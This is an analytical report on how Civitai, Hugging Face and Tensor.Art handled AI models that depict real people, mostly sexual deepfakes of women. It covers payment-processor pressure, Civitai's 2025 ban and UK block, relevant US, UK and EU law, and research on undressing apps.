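Other sites had struggled to moderate uploaded models before Civitai did. In 2022 a researcher trained a language model on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site's chief executive first suggested keeping it online with more warnings and without the features that let casual visitors try it. Staff then considered restricting it to researchers, but concluded that they could not ensure this and blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

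GitHub, a site for sharing software, faced a case closer to Civitai's in 2019, when users uploaded copies of a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. GitHub quickly disabled them for violating its rules, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies on the site in autumn 2023. GitHub failed to keep the program off even though it had far more resources than Civitai and a clear rule, and the program had one obvious purpose.

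Sites often prefer to restrict access to a model rather than remove it. They can require an account, hide the model from the front page or switch off the button that runs it. Civitai required a login for much of its NSFW material. These steps may discourage a curious visitor, but having to register will not deter someone determined to make pictures of a former partner. Gorwa and Veale see little value in such steps once people can download the file.

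The law gives hosts more reason to act on models of children than on models of adults. In the United Kingdom, the definition of an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child includes data that can be converted into one, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models would qualify. The law on intimate images of adults is much less clear about models. Civitai is an American company and may not have had British law in mind, but its rules made a similar distinction between children and adults.

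### Whether to host likeness models at all

There is a reasonable case for allowing models of real people, because satirists need to depict politicians who would never agree to it. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could imitate Xi Jinping singing, citing a licence for the underlying software that prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale object that the results would count as legitimate satire in many countries and under international human rights norms. Requiring the subject's consent would let any head of government block such a model of themselves.

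Fans also make affectionate pictures of performers, usually without harming anyone. Some people may want a model of themselves, as a few of the supporters claimed.

Civitai never checked for consent. Hawkins and colleagues propose that hosting sites require a model's maker to state whether the subject agreed, and to prove it before the model goes online. People who wanted models of themselves would lose very little under such a rule, but a husband who claimed to be acting for his wife would have to involve her.

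A consent requirement would block satire, because satirists will not have their subjects' permission. But the evidence about targets suggests that very little of the demand was for political comment, so a site could exempt politicians from the requirement and still exclude the great majority of likeness models. This exemption would leave female politicians exposed, and they have as much reason as anyone to fear sexual deepfakes.

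The real loss under a consent rule would be fan art. How much that matters depends on whether fans need a reusable model that strangers can download. A host could accept a respectful portrait of an actress but refuse a model that can generate unlimited portraits of her, respectful or not. Some hobbyists would lose something they valued, but the actress has a stronger claim to decide whether such a model exists.

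Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 3.8% of Hugging Face's models were likeness models, compared with 18.5% of Civitai's. The difference can't be attributed to the rule alone, because the two sites attract different users and the researchers filtered the two sets of files differently. Likeness models also still got onto Hugging Face despite the rule, and the site seems to have relied on people to report them.

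### What Section 230 leaves open

American law put little pressure on Civitai to choose a stricter rule. Under Section 230 of the Communications Act, added by Congress in 1996, a website is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Gorwa and Veale call Section 230 a "significant global anomaly". It often protects a host from civil claims even after a complaint, whereas under European Union law a host can become liable if it learns of specific illegal content and does not remove it promptly.

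The protection does not cover federal criminal law, and the statute expressly includes the laws against the sexual exploitation of children in that exception. That gave Civitai a strong legal reason to treat minors differently from adults. For adults, its legal position depended on what it was doing. Its claim to protection was probably strongest for likeness models that users uploaded, because that information came from someone else.

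Civitai's generator is a harder case. The user supplied the prompt and another user may have supplied the model, but a contractor working for Civitai produced the picture. Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content it was responsible for creating or developing, even "in part", and the statute leaves open whether running the generator is enough. Bounties fall between the two. Supporters wrote the requests and other users made the files, while Civitai designed the competition and sold the currency for the prizes. Civitai could argue that it offered the same neutral tools to someone who wanted a cartoon dragon. A claimant could answer that Civitai kept accepting entries after putting a notice about real people on the page.

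A woman would also need a law to sue under. Hawkins and colleagues noted that several American states had rules on AI-generated intimate imagery, but that no federal law yet prohibited generating it. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control commercial uses of their likeness and might cover a paid request for a model of someone. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether this right falls within it. The court in Philadelphia held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it does. The court for the western states, including Civitai's home state of Idaho, held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property.

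## The 2025 removal, the UK block and the move to other hosts

Civitai removed likeness models in May 2025, the same week it lost the ability to take card payments. In a post to users that October, Civitai (2025) said the trouble began in January, when payment processors told it to remove all NSFW content or lose their services. That spring, the company offered them narrower restrictions instead. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also demonetized content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, but likeness models stayed on the site.

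### The cutoff and the ban

These limits did not satisfy the card processor. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would stop serving it that Friday. Two days later, Civitai reported in an update that the processor had "pulled out a day early, without warning". Card payments therefore ended on 22 May, although the post's title and press reports give the planned date of 23 May.

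Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai said it had enough money to run for months and promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers soon. Some users asked why it did not reverse the spring limits, since they had failed. Civitai answered that specialist processors, which take on clients that others consider risky, would not begin talks unless the limits stayed.

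On 22 May 2025, the same day that card payments stopped, Civitai announced that it was removing every model and image that depicted a real person, whether a film star or a private individual (*Policy Update*, 2025). The ban applied to images and models regardless of their rating, so it covered portraits of fully dressed actresses, as well as fan art of Indiana Jones that looked like Harrison Ford. Uploaders would keep access to their files for "a short period of time".

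Civitai had now removed the difference between its rules on pictures and its rules on models, and had gone further than most critics had asked. The notice made no exception for satire or for people who had agreed to a model of themselves. Civitai did say it was working with partners on standards for verifying consent, which might let it bring some likeness models back.

The company deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. Hawkins and colleagues had counted far fewer "Celebrity" models at the end of 2024, but untagged models and nearly five more months of uploads could explain the difference. The Oxford Internet Institute had announced that earlier count in *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. It later added to the announcement that it welcomed the company's decision and expected all the models in the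 study to disappear.

New uploads would be harder to stop when the person depicted was not well known. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* pointed out that an automated system would not recognise a model of such a person.

### Payment companies or new laws

Civitai gave two reasons for the ban. It called removal "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish that week. It also cited new laws, naming the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May, and the European Union's AI Act, though neither law required the ban.

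The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person. It covers AI-generated images as "digital forgeries", meaning intimate depictions that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

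The Act also gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

These provisions concern intimate images, so the Act did not require Civitai to delete a PG portrait. Whether they cover model files is slightly less clear. The Act takes its concept of a "visual depiction" from older federal law, which includes stored data that can be converted into an image, and a lawyer might argue that a LoRA is such data. But a digital forgery must look authentic when someone views it, and nobody can view a LoRA's weights as an image. The same LoRA can also produce non-intimate images of the woman. The argument would probably fail for a likeness model with no sexual training, and no court had accepted it when Civitai made its decision.

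The EU AI Act's definition of deepfakes is not limited to sexual content, but in the Act's 2025 form, its main rule on them was a disclosure requirement. From August 2026, anyone who used AI professionally to make a deepfake was due to have to say that it was artificial, but a site could comply and still host likeness models.

Payment pressure therefore explains the ban much better than the laws do. Civitai had restricted likeness content before the Take It Down Act became law, and the deadline that week came from the payment talks. The laws may have mattered indirectly by making payment companies more nervous about anything resembling a deepfake. Publicity may have had the same effect, since 404 Media had been reporting on the site for a year and a half.

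Some doubt remains about who demanded what. Civitai never named the processor, and the only account of the negotiations is its own, written for angry customers. According to that account, the January ultimatum was about sexual content, not likenesses. The specialist processors may have asked for a ban on all real people, or they may have asked for less and Civitai chose a rule that was simple to apply.

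The ban alone did not bring back card payments. The number of Buzz buyers fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. On 13 October Civitai announced that users could pay by card again through the processor Stripe, but only on Civitai Green, a separate site limited to safe-for-work content. In the same post, the company complained that processors were nervous about open model sharing however strong its safety measures were. A month later, it credited its moderation for winning Stripe's service. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, though the second appeared in a post praising the moderation system and a supplier that had helped build it.

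### The objection to payment companies as censors

Many people who dislike deepfakes also dislike the role card processors played in Civitai's ban on them. Processors hold no hearings and publish no reasons, and a site dropped by one may find that all the others apply the same standard. Civitai wrote in October that it wanted to make sure no payment processor, government or "any other gatekeeper" could shut down creative AI.

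The complaint predates AI-generated images. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* reports that Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to Pornhub in 2020, and that the American Civil Liberties Union asked federal regulators to investigate Mastercard's treatment of sex workers. One critic in the article argued that such exclusions push adult performers towards services that take far more of their income.

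This objection is strong against the January ultimatum as Civitai described it, which would have removed lawful drawings of people who do not exist. It is weaker against the removal of likeness models, because the women depicted had not agreed to them and there was a good case for removing them whatever a bank thought. Civitai could also have written a narrower rule at any time since 2023, with exceptions for satire and for people who consented. Because it waited, it had to write a rule in a week, under terms set by companies with no reason to care about either exception.

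### The block on British users

Two months later, Civitai made a separate decision to withdraw from the United Kingdom. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a post by Shakes Fist on the technology site Slashdot, quoted the announcement, which set the cutoff at 11:59 p.m. UTC on 24 July 2025. That was 12:59 a.m. on 25 July in Britain, the day new child-safety duties under the Online Safety Act took effect.

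A forum post, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, reproduces the page that British visitors saw. On that page, Civitai wrote that the Act imposed biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff, even on platforms based abroad. It said it had looked into compliance and decided that it was not feasible.

White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act* explains that the child-safety duties cover services that let users share content with one another and that significant numbers of children use or are likely to use. Risk assessments are compulsory. According to Kingsley Napley's *New Child Safety Duties Under the Online Safety Act* (2025), platforms first had to assess the risk from illegal content, then had three months to work out whether children could access them. In *Online age checks must be in force from tomorrow*,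 Ofcom said it would examine whether the platforms it was scrutinising could tell which users were children, and how their moderation tools identified harmful material.

Civitai exaggerated the other two points. It would have needed age checks because it allowed pornography, but the Act does not require them on every site with user-generated content. Ofcom also accepts non-biometric methods, such as credit-card and mobile-network checks. The Act allows senior managers to be prosecuted for particular failures, such as not answering Ofcom's formal demands for information, but it does not make ordinary staff liable for what users post.

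The cost would still have been considerable for a small company that had just lost half its paying customers. The threat of enforcement was also real. By October 2025, Ofcom (2025) had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, and had fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to engage with it. Ofcom also said it would keep sites that had restricted British access on its watchlist.

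The block did very little to protect British women who might be targets, because someone in another country could still use a model of a British actress. The United Kingdom was among the most common home countries of the people Wagner and Cetinic identified. The block also made it harder for a woman in Britain to check whether the site still held anything depicting her.

### Copies on other sites

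Some users, alarmed by the spring limits, began saving likeness models before Civitai announced the ban. They organised an archiving project on the chat service Discord, which had more than 100 members by late May. Civitai made many files inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one member said the group could not back up "many thousands" of models. In a Telegram channel for making nonconsensual pornography, a prolific creator complained of being affected by the removal.

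By July 2025 the Discord group had several hundred members, and copies of the deleted models were turning up on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them. The uploaders had given them generic names, so people visiting the page or searching for a celebrity couldn't tell whom they depicted.

404 Media identified them with file hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Civitai used the standard SHA-256 method, which produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Renaming a file or moving it to another site doesn't change its hash, but altering even one bit of its contents produces a completely different one. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash that a match is practically proof of a copy.

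Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the name, former address and hash of each model that Civitai deleted, and they gave 404 Media the list. The reporter could compare it with the archivists' records of what they had moved. This comparison can identify only exact copies that someone has recorded, so 5,000 is a minimum, equal to about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Nobody knows how many of the rest survive on private computers, but users had downloaded likeness models millions of times before the ban.

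Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. 404 Media read the company's rules more narrowly than Hawkins and colleagues had. It found a ban on sexual content created without explicit consent, but nothing that expressly prohibited a model of a real person. Civitai had just closed the same gap in its own rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models of teenage celebrities whose addresses Transformer had sent it.

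Other makers moved to Tensor.Art, a site more like Civitai, using its feature for importing Civitai models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 Tensor.Art announced it was "temporarily" restricting NSFW content and content based on real celebrities, and switching off the import feature. The site blamed card companies and regulators, and said the imports had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

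After the models moved to a second site that depended on hobbyists' money, payment pressure thus reached that site too. It has had no visible effect on Hugging Face, a company worth billions of dollars whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. The ban probably reduced casual use, because people now had to know where to look, but determined users could still get thousands of files.

### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

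A year later, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) found a different problem on Hugging Face. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, they examined the site's Spaces, small apps that run AI models in a web browser. They used a language model to read the code of the most-liked Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. They then asked each of the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did.

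To see what people wanted from such tools, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of the 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

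Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That may be true of similar image-editing apps, but the figure is weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole, which most people use for other purposes. A language model did the sorting, and humans checked only some of the results. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

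The report does not mention former Civitai models. Recognisable people accounted for only 3.6% of the requests, whereas actors and other public figures made up most of the identified targets on Civitai. Part of this difference comes from the difficulty of identifying private people on Civitai. Image-editing tools may also explain some of it, because they need no training and work from one photograph, which could be a user's only picture of a colleague. These tools do not require a likeness model, so a ban on such models does not affect them.

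Hugging Face's response is known mainly from a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent to its chief executive on 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and was working on it. The company had also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole site was not technically possible. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce nonconsensual intimate imagery. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst apps without watching every user, though it does not refute the company's claim, since testing an app is much easier than watching everything people do with it.

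The EU has since amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that are designed to make nonconsensual intimate imagery or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban covers an undressing app more clearly than a LoRA that reproduces an actress's face.

### Civitai in late 2026

MIT Technology Review reported in early 2026 that many deepfake bounties and winning files were still on Civitai after the ban. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the company's changelogs from August to 20 November 2026, includes several fixes to the bounty system but no removal of old bounties, so some may still be there.

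The ban on new likeness content probably remains in force. Civitai told users about even minor changes to its terms that autumn, such as a narrower rule on flatulence, so it would very likely have announced the return of celebrity models. The changelogs also include no system for verifying consent and no return to Britain.

Civitai has split into two sites. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* dates the split to April 2026, when civitai.com became the SFW site and mature content moved to civitai.red. A model can have a different title and cover on each site, but both offer the same files.

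Civitai splits payment in a similar way, selling one kind of Buzz for SFW use, which people can buy by card, and another for mature content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's sales page, describes civitai.red as taking only cryptocurrency. The changelogs confirm that Civitai accepts both cards and cryptocurrency, but they don't show which site takes which.

Bounties continue, and in October 2026 Civitai began checking entries against other makers' models to prevent anyone from winning with a stolen file. It also started refusing uploads that duplicate a model already live on the site. The same kind of matching could stop people from re-uploading the likeness models that Civitai deleted in 2025, if the company kept their hashes. Civitai has described the check only as a protection for makers.

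In November Civitai added a service that lets users hire a maker of their choice to produce something such as a LoRA. Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz and releases it to the maker 48 hours after the buyer accepts the work. Bounties offered a less orderly version of this in 2023. If the requests are private, any that break the ban will be much harder for outsiders to count than the public bounties were for Ghosh and colleagues.

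American law now gives victims some help with images. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal rules of the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the Act covers sites, apps and services that provide a forum for user-generated content, which seem to include Civitai and Hugging Face. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088.

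The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services because they appeared to have no process for removing images. It was evidently willing to treat a company that makes fake nudes as a platform. It asked the services for a removal process but did not order them to take their tools offline. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on Civitai can therefore demand that the site remove it within 48 hours, but the Act gives her no such right over the LoRA that produced it.
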